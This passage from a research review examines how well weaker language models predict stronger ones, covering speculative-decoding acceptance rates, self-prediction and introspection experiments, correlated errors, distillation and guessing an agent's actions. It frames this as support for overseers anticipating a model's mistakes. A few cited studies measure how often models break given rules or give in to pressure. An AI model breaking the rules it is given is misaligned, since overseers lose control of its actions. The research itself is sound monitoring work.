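According to this formula, the rate rises with a better predictor and falls with a better target. Replacing the weakest predictor (perplexity 29.8) with the strongest (12.6) raises the rate by about 0.12. Replacing the weakest target (15.6) with the strongest (about 9.5) lowers it by about 0.08. A one-point change in perplexity has a larger effect for the target, but the predictors varied over a much wider range and accounted for more of the variation in the rate.

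The formula explains 60% of the variation in the acceptance rates, and one half of it is more reliable than the other. For any one target, better predictors almost always had higher rates. A simple curve based on the predictor's perplexity explained 96% to 98% of the variation for each of the four Qwen1.5 targets. On that curve, halving the predictor's perplexity adds about 0.10 to its acceptance rate for Qwen1.5-110B.

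The effect of the target is much less clear. With OPT-125M as the predictor, the acceptance rate fell from 0.60 to 0.52 as the Qwen1.5 target grew from 14 to 110 billion parameters, but rose from 0.60 to 0.71 as the OPT target grew from 13 to 66 billion. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog conclude that, for a fixed predictor, the acceptance rate has no consistent relation to the target's perplexity. The positive term in their formula may partly reflect the OPT targets, which have the highest perplexities and include the two most predictable models in the survey. At least among these models, a stronger target is therefore not always harder to predict token by token.

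The paper also calculates the most efficient size for the predictor, since a larger predictor is right more often but takes longer to write its proposals. The calculated optimum is 0.27% of the target's parameters plus about 87 million. The best predictor is therefore around 110 times smaller than a 14-billion-parameter target and almost 300 times smaller than a 110-billion-parameter one. The paper's headline ratio of 200 is a rough middle value for targets in this size range. For extremely large targets, the extra 87 million hardly matters, and the formula approaches a ratio of about 370.

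This ratio gives the best trade-off between speed and accuracy, but a larger predictor can be more accurate. With OPT-13B as the target, OPT-2.7B had an acceptance rate of 0.68 and OPT-125M had 0.60. Yet the system took 4.4 seconds to write 250 tokens with the larger predictor and 2.5 seconds with the smaller one. When speed does not matter, the strongest available predictor is the best choice for anticipating a model's output.

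### The objection that easy tokens inflate the rate

An acceptance rate is an average over all tokens, so a comma counts as much as the choice of a method. A rate of 0.85 could mean that the two models overlap by 85% at every position, or that they agree completely on 70% of the tokens and overlap by only 50% on the other 30%. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, although they would have very different consequences for someone who relies on the prediction.

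Real text looks more like the second case. Xia and colleagues report that when Qwen3-0.6B proposed seven tokens per round to Qwen3-8B under the greedy rule, an average of 3.05 were accepted. At least a quarter of rounds had all seven accepted, and at least another quarter had one or none. If every token had the same chance of acceptance, with the same average, only about 19% of rounds would reach seven. The smaller model therefore has long stretches where it is nearly always right, separated by places where it fails quickly.

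Many of these failures occur where the target's prediction is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found that the target's entropy tended to be higher at the rejected token than at the accepted tokens before it, for all three types of predictor they examined. An and colleagues found a strong link between the target's confidence in a token and the chance of acceptance. The rejections at "wait" and "however" that Meng observed in a pair of DeepSeek models fit this pattern.

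Under the greedy rule, some mismatches occur because the target's top two tokens are nearly tied. Sharma gives a formula for the smallest KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, at which the predictor's top choice can differ from the target's. The minimum is 0.37 when the target splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens, but only 0.0002 when the split is 51 to 49. A mismatch at a near tie is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability.

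Near ties cannot explain everything, because small models also do worse at reproducing the target's range of options when that range is wide. When both models sample from their probabilities, a predictor that matches the target exactly has an acceptance rate of 1, even where the target gives several tokens similar probabilities. Yet Zhou and colleagues found shorter accepted stretches on the benchmarks with higher entropy. With Qwen3-4B as the target and both models at temperature 1, one of their best predictors averaged 4.97 tokens per round on the five benchmarks with the lowest entropy and 3.42 on the other five.

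Abdellatif's results for the unprepared Llama pair show that a predictor can also fail where the target puts most of its probability on one token. Higher entropy was only weakly associated with lower acceptance, with rank correlations between −0.15 and −0.20. Chat had the highest entropy of the four kinds of text but also the highest acceptance. Failures where the target puts most of its probability on one token matter more to the argument about smarter agents. If the target puts 99% on the correct result of a calculation and the predictor puts 10% on it, the predictor has failed to do something the target can do.

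In the best recent pairs, the weaker and stronger models' top choices differ on a small share of tokens. Under the greedy rule, this share is one minus the acceptance rate. On the equal-chance estimates in the table above, it is roughly 4% when Gemma4-E2B predicts Gemma4-31B on school mathematics, and about 24% when Qwen3-0.6B predicts Qwen3-8B in chat. That is roughly 40 to 240 mismatches in a 1,000-token answer. Many will be harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", but the acceptance rate does not show how many would have changed the answer.

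The acceptance rate also doesn't measure the consequences of a miss, because the system corrects the predictor after every rejection. Suppose the target model proves a theorem by contradiction. Three tokens might establish that approach, and the next 200 might follow from them almost mechanically. A predictor that misses the three and gets the 200 right has an acceptance rate of over 98%, but without the corrections it would have written a different proof.

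## The view that similarity matters more than strength

In the survey by Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, OPT-125M predicted the largest OPT model much better than it predicted the largest Qwen model. The Qwen model is stronger, which may explain some of the difference. But the two OPT models also come from the same developer and were trained on similar text, so they may tend to write the same things. A predictor that resembles its target will often produce the same output, whether or not that output is good.

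Similarly, the chess network Maia, which imitates amateurs, matched Leela's moves more often than the much stronger Stockfish did. This is perhaps because Maia and Leela are both neural networks, while Stockfish is a traditional engine.

Most of the evidence comes from self-prediction, because no other model is as similar to a model as itself. If a model predicts its own behaviour better than a more capable model does, prediction accuracy must depend on more than strength.

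### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues test whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Suppose a model answers "Togo" when asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, the researchers describe the same request as a hypothetical and ask for the second character of the model's response. The correct answer is "o". They ask for a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical framing and continue the list. They also forbid written reasoning, since a model that first wrote "Togo" could then copy out the second letter.

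The experiment has four steps:

1. Record the target's answers on six kinds of task, including Wikipedia sentences to complete, lists of countries and colours, and science questions.
2. Fine-tune the target (that is, train the finished model further) on about 30,000 hypothetical questions about its own answers.
3. Fine-tune a second model on the same number and mix of questions about the first. The answers come from the fine-tuned target, because step 2 slightly changes its behaviour.
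4. Test both models on six other kinds of task, such as lists of animals, story sentences and exam questions.

The tasks in step 4 are new to both models, but the properties are the same ones they trained on, such as the first word, the second character or whether a number is even.

Before training, GPT-4o correctly predicted properties of its own responses 32.6% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common response. Training raised this to 49.4%, and it raised Llama 3.1 70B from 26.4% to 48.5%. Accuracy varied widely by property. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time about whether its multiple-choice answer would fall within a given set of options, but only 9% of the time about the third word of its response.

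GPT-4o and Llama 70B each predicted itself more accurately than the other model predicted it. GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy, 17 points below Llama's own score, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, 13 points below GPT-4o's own score. If one of the two were simply better at answering such questions, it should have predicted both models more accurately. GPT-3.5 was an exception, predicting itself only 0.8 points better than the best of the other models did.

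More training data did not help GPT-4o much in predicting Llama. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 35.2% with 10,000, then stopped improving. With 30,000 examples it was 35.1%, but in the main experiment it was 31.8% for the same pair and amount of data, so differences of about three points between runs mean little. Changing "you" to "another model" in the training questions also made little difference. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 went from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

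### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation. If asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model would first compute the continuation, "Fuji", internally, and its later layers would then pick out the "u". The model needs no stored facts about itself for this, because it only has to compute its normal output and report on it.

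This would explain why accuracy falls quickly for later parts of a response. GPT-4o correctly predicted its first word 62% of the time, its second 15% and its third 9%. The first word is available to the model almost at once, but the third depends on words it has not yet written. Most models also failed to beat a baseline that always guesses the most common response on questions about long outputs, such as the name of a story's main character, the length of a response or whether a film review would be positive.

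Self-simulation would also explain how the models learned probabilities that were missing from their training data. The training examples gave only each model's most likely response. Yet when Llama 70B predicted the second character of the animals it would name, its stated probabilities were off by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 21.3 for the outsider. On questions about ethical choices, however, the outsider's probabilities were closer to Llama's behaviour than Llama's own were.

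In another test, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour, whereas one that simulated itself would update its predictions. The effect was weaker in Llama 70B and GPT-3.5.

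Models trained to predict another model may also have been simulating. Binder and colleagues compared every model's predictions with every model's behaviour, and the predictions of all nine models trained this way matched their own behaviour better than their target's. GPT-4o trained on Llama's answers predicted Llama correctly 32% of the time, but the same predictions matched GPT-4o's own behaviour 42% of the time. It seems to have learned how to answer this kind of question while still basing its answers on what it would do. If so, such a model's accuracy depends largely on how often its own response shares the relevant property with the target's, and training on thousands more examples of the target's behaviour will do little to change that.

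### Similarity as a rival explanation

A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it could be its own best predictor without special access to itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tried to separate the effect of similarity from that of special access. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them.

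The researchers obtained two scores from each model for pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The direct score is the log probability the model gives the first sentence minus the log probability it gives the second, so a positive score means the model is more likely to write the first. The prompted score comes from asking the model which sentence is better English, or whether each is acceptable, and measuring how strongly it favours one answer. If models have privileged access, a model's prompted scores should follow its own direct scores more closely than they follow the direct scores of an almost identical model.

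For every pairing of a model A with a model B, including A with itself, the researchers calculated the correlation between A's prompted scores and B's direct scores. They then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes:

correlation of A's prompted with B's direct scores = constant + b × (correlation of A's direct with B's direct scores) + adjustment for the relationship between A and B

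The second term accounts for how similarly the two models behave. The adjustment for the relationship between A and B is zero when they are the same model. For any other relationship, such as two models from one family, it is the amount by which A predicts B better or worse than similarity alone would suggest. Privileged access would make these adjustments negative, because A would find it harder to predict B than to predict itself, even at equal similarity.

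None of the adjustments was significantly negative. The coefficient b was 0.10, so more similar models predicted each other better. The adjustments for models from the same family and for unrelated models were both +0.05, which means that models predicted themselves slightly less well than the formula implied. This last result is weak evidence because it depends on the effect of similarity being linear all the way up to the maximum, which is the similarity of a model to itself.

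Seed variants, which are models with the same design and training procedure but different random starting numbers, avoid that problem. The study included seed variants of the OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their direct scores were so alike that, in a separate regression, Song and colleagues found no significant difference in similarity between a pair of variants and a model paired with itself. Each variant still has its own parameters and does its own computation, so privileged access should give a model an advantage over its variants, but the researchers found none.

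They repeated the test by asking models which of two words better continued a text. Some texts were nonsense or random strings of words, which have no right answer, so two models could not agree on these just because both were correct. Again, similarity predicted the results, and being the same model did not improve the prediction.

The study does not show that similarity explains the results of Binder and colleagues. The correlations between prompted and direct scores never exceeded 0.25 in the grammar test, which left little room for an advantage to appear. The prompts also asked about English, whereas Binder and colleagues asked models about their own responses and trained them to answer. Before that training, their models were poor at predicting themselves too. Neither team ran a stronger test, which would repeat the fine-tuning experiment with a seed variant of the target as the other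 predictor. If the variant predicted the target about as well as the target predicted itself, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage.

Song and colleagues also found that strength matters. The prompted answers of larger models were better predictors, especially of other large models, perhaps because larger models understand the questions better.

### Behaviour that outsiders predict just as well

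Even a model's advantage in predicting itself disappears on some questions. In the first version of their paper, Binder and colleagues asked Llama 70B and GPT-4o, after training, whether Llama would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%. The published version lists this question among those on which most models failed to beat the baseline.

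Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found the same pattern across a much wider range of behaviour. They looked for odd responses in real conversations, edited the prompt and reran the model to see whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits, both on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Results on narrower tasks conflict. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues (2026) found that models predicted themselves better than other models did when the edit removed a hint from the prompt.

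This result is a problem for the similarity view as well as for privileged access. Qwen and Llama come from different families, so on the similarity view each should have been better at predicting itself, even without privileged access. One explanation is that simulating a single response does not help with this task, because the model would have to simulate many runs of two different prompts and compare the results.

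Newer and stronger models also predict their own general tendencies little better than those of other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It measured how often each model misbehaved, gave in to pressure or answered correctly under different conditions, and asked the model to predict those rates after seeing the exact test questions. On average, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking a model about itself. The frontier models' predictions also fitted the behaviour of smaller models about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own behaviour.

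Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training improved predictions of the kind it covered, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly matched how the models had behaved before. Binder and colleagues saw the opposite when they changed GPT-4o. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes a single response when it processes a prompt, so training can teach it to report that response. They suggest that the model can only memorise a rate across many situations, because no single computation contains that rate.

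### What remains of privileged access

Part of the dispute is about what should count as privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could using the same amount of computation or less. The paper responds to a claim that models can report their own sampling temperature.

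In the first experiment, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In the second experiment, the models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its text, but their accuracy was no better than chance in either case, so the experiment could hardly have revealed an advantage. Temperature is also a poor test of self-knowledge because the software applies it after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the model can only infer it from the words that come out, as any reader could.

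Song and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues found evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models. But by their own definition, self-simulation gives little advantage over an outsider that can run the target. Running Llama once and reading the second character of its response takes about as much compute as asking Llama what that character would be. The advantage matters only when the outsider cannot run the target or is used to save the compute of running it, as a weak predictor is.

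Later reviews mostly accept the measured advantage but interpret it narrowly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model can model itself better than other models can, because it can use its own learned abstractions, but that this does not show explicit awareness of its own processing. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that simulating one's own response uses privileged access, but argue that introspection also requires a model to represent its internal states as such.

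Singh and colleagues also show that a test can easily overstate a model's self-knowledge. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal states. A simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels as well or better. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, therefore designed a task in which the text reveals nothing about the relevant internal state. Four models had to repeat a fixed sentence while raising a score based on that state. The effects were small and varied between models and datasets.

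The best-supported advantage is therefore narrow. After fine-tuning, some models predict simple properties of their own short responses much better than differently built models do. Self-simulation can explain this, but the experiments do not show whether a nearly identical model would predict them just as well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence of a wider advantage. It reports that models' explanations of their own answers carry more predictive information than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

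### Weak relatives and strong strangers

A weak predictor can be related to its target, for example as a smaller model from the same family, an earlier version, or a model trained on the target's output. If similarity matters enough, such a predictor could predict the target better than a stronger model from another developer.

A related model can agree with a target more often than an unrelated model that is ten points more accurate. Suppose the target is right on 90% of a set of four-option questions, an unrelated model on 85% and a weaker related model on 75%. If the unrelated model's errors are independent of the target's, the two agree on 77% of questions. Now suppose the target also gets right everything that the related model gets right. Those two then agree on at least 75% of questions, and on up to 85% if the related model gives the same wrong answer every time the target is wrong.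 The related model has the higher agreement once it repeats more than a fifth of the target's errors. The example does not show whether real models share errors to this extent.

The comparisons that Binder and colleagues made allow a rough check. Each outsider in this table trained on the target's behaviour.

| Target | Target itself | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
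| GPT-4o | 49% | 42% | – | 37% | 32% |
| Llama 70B | 49% | – | 32% | – | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | – | 37% | 34% | – |

GPT-4 and Llama 70B are of broadly similar ability, but GPT-4 was five points better at predicting GPT-4o, which comes from the same developer. This fits the similarity view. However, GPT-3.5, which also comes from that developer but is weaker than Llama 70B, was five points worse than Llama at predicting GPT-4o. This is the only direct comparison here between a weaker model from the same developer and a stronger model from a different one.

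GPT-3.5 may have lost partly because of the format. To name the second character of a response without writing anything down, a model has to work out the response and then extract the character, and GPT-3.5 struggled with this even when predicting itself. A weak related model that offered its own output as the guess would not need to extract anything. OpenAI has also not disclosed how much these three models have in common, so GPT-3.5 may be less closely related to the other two than its name suggests.

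The row for Llama fits the similarity view better. GPT-4o is far more capable than GPT-3.5, and neither is related to Llama, yet GPT-4o predicted Llama only two points more accurately. Llama predicted itself 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o did. On these tasks, switching to a stronger unrelated model helped much less than switching to Llama itself.

All of these models are now several generations old, and the test covers only simple properties of mostly short responses. A better test would train a range of models of known ability, some related to a single strong model and some not, to predict that model from the same record of its behaviour. It would also cover longer outputs and agent actions.

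The value of using a related model probably depends on the behaviour too. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model. They took the correlation between its measured rates and the average of other models' rates, corrected it for noise, squared it and subtracted the result from 1. The model-specific share was about 4% for which academic subjects are hard for a model, so almost any other model can be used to predict this. The share was about 97% for whether agents break rules they were given, so the average of other models is nearly useless there. A related model can improve most on an unrelated one when the model-specific share is high, provided that it shares the target's particular tendencies.

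## Whether weaker models reach the same answers

A weaker model can predict a stronger model's answer by answering the question itself. The prediction is correct if both models answer correctly or both make the same mistake. Researchers have studied shared mistakes closely, partly because they worry that models checking each other's work will miss the same errors.

### How CAPA measures similarity

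Goel and colleagues calculate CAPA, their version of chance-corrected agreement, from the models' probabilities. Suppose each of two models picks an option at random according to its own probabilities, p₁ and p₂. The chance that they pick the same one is the sum of p₁ × p₂ over all the options. The observed agreement is this chance averaged over all questions.

The expected agreement depends on P₁ and P₂, the average probability that each model gives to the correct option:

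expected = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

The second term assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA applies the formula for chance-corrected agreement to the observed and expected figures.

Observed agreement, like the acceptance rate for tokens, does not count a near tie as a complete disagreement. Two models that split their probability 51 to 49 in opposite directions have an observed agreement of 0.50. Two models that favour the same option, one by 99 to 1 and the other by 51 to 49, score only slightly higher, at 0.51.

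Uncertainty lowers CAPA even for identical models. Suppose a model gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question. Its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. CAPA could therefore rise because models have become more confident, even if they haven't become more alike. Goel and colleagues found the same main trend with a version that uses only each model's top choice, so confidence alone probably doesn't explain their result.

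### Similarity between equally strong models

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options) and Big-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks). The models ranged from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, all well behind the current frontier. The researchers sorted them into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, which means that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

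The researchers checked whether question difficulty could explain the trend. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found about the same average similarity at every level, with a slight increase for the hardest questions.

Similarity rose faster with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, perhaps because developers use similar data when they further train base models to follow instructions. The base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had a CAPA score of 0.04, while the tuned versions scored 0.17. Even 0.17 is only slightly higher than the score expected for two unrelated models.

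All of these comparisons are between models of similar accuracy. They show that a strong model predicts another strong model better than accuracy alone would suggest, but they don't directly test how well a weak model predicts a strong one.

### How often two wrong models give the same answer

A simpler measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and four-option questions, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

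The figures are even higher on other exams. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On hard finance questions in *FinExam-10K* (2026), the most popular wrong option typically received 92% of the wrong answers, compared with about 60% expected from random choice. But random choice is too low a baseline because examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so two models can choose the same one without being similar in other ways.

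Models also share errors on questions that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on numerical estimation questions. Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values. The paper estimates that pooling 30 guesses from different models is worth only about 1.65 independent guesses, so asking many weak models adds little to asking one.

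*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this correlation is automatic, because all three models' errors on a question depend on the same outcome. For example, two forecasters who always say 50% would have identical errors.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer, after accounting for tempting options. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, with five answers per question from each model. For each pair, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one was wrong. To correct for chance, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each question's wrong answers.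 The corrected score averaged about 0.14, so pairs still shared more errors than tempting options would explain.

The same experiment gives some support to the similarity view. Tieman and Markou measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing their replies to open-ended prompts together, since replies with more patterns in common compress into a smaller file. After removing the effect of character frequency, they compared this measure with the errors the models shared on the benchmarks. The shared-error score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. The link remained after they controlled for accuracy, the accuracy gap and similarity of meaning, but it was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 between distance in writing and shared errors.

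### How much question difficulty explains

Two models can appear to share errors because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models answer a set of two-option questions. Each is right 95% of the time on the easy half and 45% of the time on the hard half, and their errors are independent within each half. They agree on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, so the usual baseline for chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. The chance-corrected score is therefore 0.30, all of it due to the difference in difficulty between the two halves.

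Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added question difficulty to the baseline. They used a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. With this baseline, the excess correlation between models on the two leaderboards shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs.

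This correction can also remove too much. The method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a weakness, it treats the questions they miss because of it as hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlations between them almost disappeared, then returned as the researchers added models from other developers. The researchers could not tell from the HELM data whether the models were independent or all alike in ways the method could not detect. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two groups, apparently by developer and model family, so difficulty did not explain all of the correlation there.

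The reason models agree matters for choosing a predictor, though not to someone who only wants a correct prediction. If models share errors because the questions are hard, any model of the right ability will do, but if the cause is common training, a model related to the target should do better.

### Pairs with a large gap

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on pairs of unequal strength. They fitted formulas that estimate agreement from both models' accuracy and whether they share a developer. The Hugging Face formulas also include size and architecture. The table gives their estimates for models from different developers. "Weak" means one standard deviation below the average accuracy on the same leaderboard, and "strong" means one above.

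| Leaderboard | Pair | Agreement on all questions | When at least one is wrong | When both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Weak and weak | 58% | 23% | 52% |
| HELM | Weak and strong | 66% | 20% | 58% |
| HELM | Strong and strong | 86% | 32% | 74% |
| Hugging Face | Weak and weak | 46% | 26% | 39% |
| Hugging Face | Weak and strong | 46% | 22% | 38% |
| Hugging Face | Strong and strong | 55% | 26% | 45% |

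These are estimates from a simple formula, and individual pairs of models vary widely around them. On HELM, for example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

On HELM, a weak model agrees with a strong one more often than with another weak one, because the strong model is right more often. Most of the agreement comes from questions that both get right. The first two figures for the weak and strong pair imply that both models are right on about 57% of questions, give the same wrong answer on about 9%, and give different answers on about 34%.

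Agreement on right answers is weak evidence that a predictor can anticipate a target's mistakes. If the two models are each right 95% of the time, they agree on at least 90% of questions even if they never give the same wrong answer. In that case, an overseer who used the predictor's answers to anticipate the target's errors would miss all of them.

More surprisingly, when both models get a question wrong, a weak predictor matches a strong target's answer slightly more often than a weak target's on HELM, and almost equally often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. If stronger models made different kinds of mistakes from weaker ones, the match rate should be lower for strong targets. This could be a selection effect, since the few questions that a strong model gets wrong may have especially tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key.

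*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives indirect evidence about wider gaps in accuracy. It tested whether disagreement between two models reveals when an answer is wrong, which works only if the models make different mistakes. On MMLU, another set of exam questions, disagreement worked about as well for pairs 6 points apart in accuracy as for pairs 47 points apart. It worked best for models of the same size from different families. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it worked better when the gap was wider, perhaps because the stronger model knew more facts. On school mathematics, the size of the gap had no clear effect.

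Whether a predictor's strength or its relation to the target matters more for agreement depends on the leaderboard. On HELM, replacing a weak predictor with a strong one raises agreement with a strong target by 20 percentage points, while sharing a developer adds about 1. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the stronger predictor adds 9 points, but sharing both a developer and a base architecture adds 11. There, a weak relative would agree with a strong target on 57% of questions, compared with 55% for a strong unrelated model. When both predictor and target are wrong, the figures are 52% and 45%. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes many modified versions of the same base models, so relatives there may be much closer than two products from the same company.

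The evidence from answers mostly favours the view that strength matters. A weak predictor misses every question that the target can answer and it cannot, however similar the two models are. Similarity seems to matter more for predicting which mistake the target will make. The claim that most of a stronger model's output is predictable has less support from answers than from tokens, since the weak predictor misses about a third of the strong target's answers on HELM and over half on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

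### Training a small model to copy a large one

A predictor might do better if it trains on the target's answers. In knowledge distillation, a model called the student learns from the outputs of another model, the teacher, which is usually larger. How closely the student matches the teacher is its fidelity, and researchers measure it in two ways. One is top-1 agreement, which is the same as top-choice agreement for tokens. The other is KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities:

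KL = Σ p(teacher) × ln[p(teacher) / p(student)]

The sum covers every option, and the result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the teacher gives three options 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 60%, 10% and 30%. Their top choices match, but the divergence is 0.22 because the student swaps the other two probabilities.

A student model can become more accurate without becoming a faithful copy of its teacher. It can even surpass the teacher's accuracy, but only if its copy is imperfect, because a perfect copy would repeat all the teacher's mistakes.

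Stanton and colleagues found this pattern in 2021, mostly with networks that classify images. On handwritten digits, a small student network matched a teacher of the same design on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 categories, a student also of the same design as its teacher fell far short of that, even with extra training images. With little training data, the student was more accurate than its teacher. Adding data made it match the teacher more closely but lowered its accuracy.

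The student was as large as its teacher, so its size could not be the main obstacle. One problem was that training failed to produce a close match even on the images the student was trained on. When the teacher was a group of three networks that was much more accurate than any single one, students that copied it more closely did have higher accuracy.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) re-examined the question in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* by varying how much data the student saw. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, a student that learned from the correct labels reached 35% accuracy, while one that learned from the teacher reached 61%. With all the images, learning from the teacher added only 2 points. Students that gained more accuracy from the teacher also tended to match it more closely. This finding partly revises the earlier conclusion, although no student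 matched its teacher perfectly.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also trained a small GPT-style language model on books, with teachers of three sizes. The student predicted the text better when its teacher was larger, so a wider gap in size did not stop it from learning. However, the student could get better at predicting text without matching the larger teachers more often. Copying the teacher's outputs also did not make the student work in the same way. In the language experiments, these students' internal features were often less like the teacher's than those of students trained without a teacher.

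The clearest figures on how closely a student language model matches its teacher come from small models trained for speculative decoding. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B's top choice matched Qwen3-8B's on roughly 76% to 85% of tokens. Matching final answers is harder when the teacher is far stronger, because the gap in accuracy limits how often the two can agree. Distillation can raise that limit only by making the student more accurate.

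Copying can also fail when a larger model is trained on a smaller model's answers. Goel and colleagues trained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the answers of models with 1 to 3 billion, using 15 tasks with two possible answers. The smaller models had already been trained on correct answers and were right 79% of the time on average. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75% to about 82%, so they had not simply copied the smaller models.

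To see where the students differed from their small teacher, the researchers trained another version of each student on correct answers and looked at questions that this version got right and the teacher got wrong. On new questions of this kind, the student trained on the teacher's answers rejected the teacher's wrong answer 72% of the time. Even on the examples it had trained on, where it was taught to give the wrong answer, it rejected that answer 56% of the time.

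## Whether weaker models can name an agent's next action

An agent's next action often depends on reasoning that the predictor has no access to, which should make it harder to predict than the next word of a text. Most of the evidence comes from engineers who want agents to run faster. An agent reasons, calls a tool, waits for the result and then reasons again. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *SPORK* that tool calls took up 16% to 37% of the running time on three sets of tasks.

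Action speculation overlaps the waiting with the reasoning. It applies the idea behind speculative decoding to whole actions instead of tokens. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The target starts working out its next action.
2. Meanwhile, a faster predictor guesses the action, and the system carries out the guess.
3. When the target decides, the system compares its action with the guess. If they match, the result is already available. If not, the system discards the result and carries out the target's action.

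A wrong guess about the agent's next action wastes some computing but doesn't change what the agent does. The guesses are meant to make the agent faster, but the share that are correct also measures how well one model predicts another's actions.

The speedup is a poor measure of accuracy. In the version that Ye and colleagues analyse, a correct guess means that the next step is already under way, so the system makes no new guess during that step. If p is the accuracy of a guess and h is the share of steps guessed correctly, then h = p(1 − h), so h = p/(1 + p). Even a perfect and instant predictor (p = 1) would therefore save only half of the time.

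The method also limits which actions researchers study. A system can safely look up an order or open a web page in advance, but it cannot take back a payment or an email. Bai and colleagues therefore speculate only on tools that read information, and several of the scores below count only such actions. Those scores give little evidence about the irreversible actions that an overseer would most want to foresee.

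### Chess, customer service and web search

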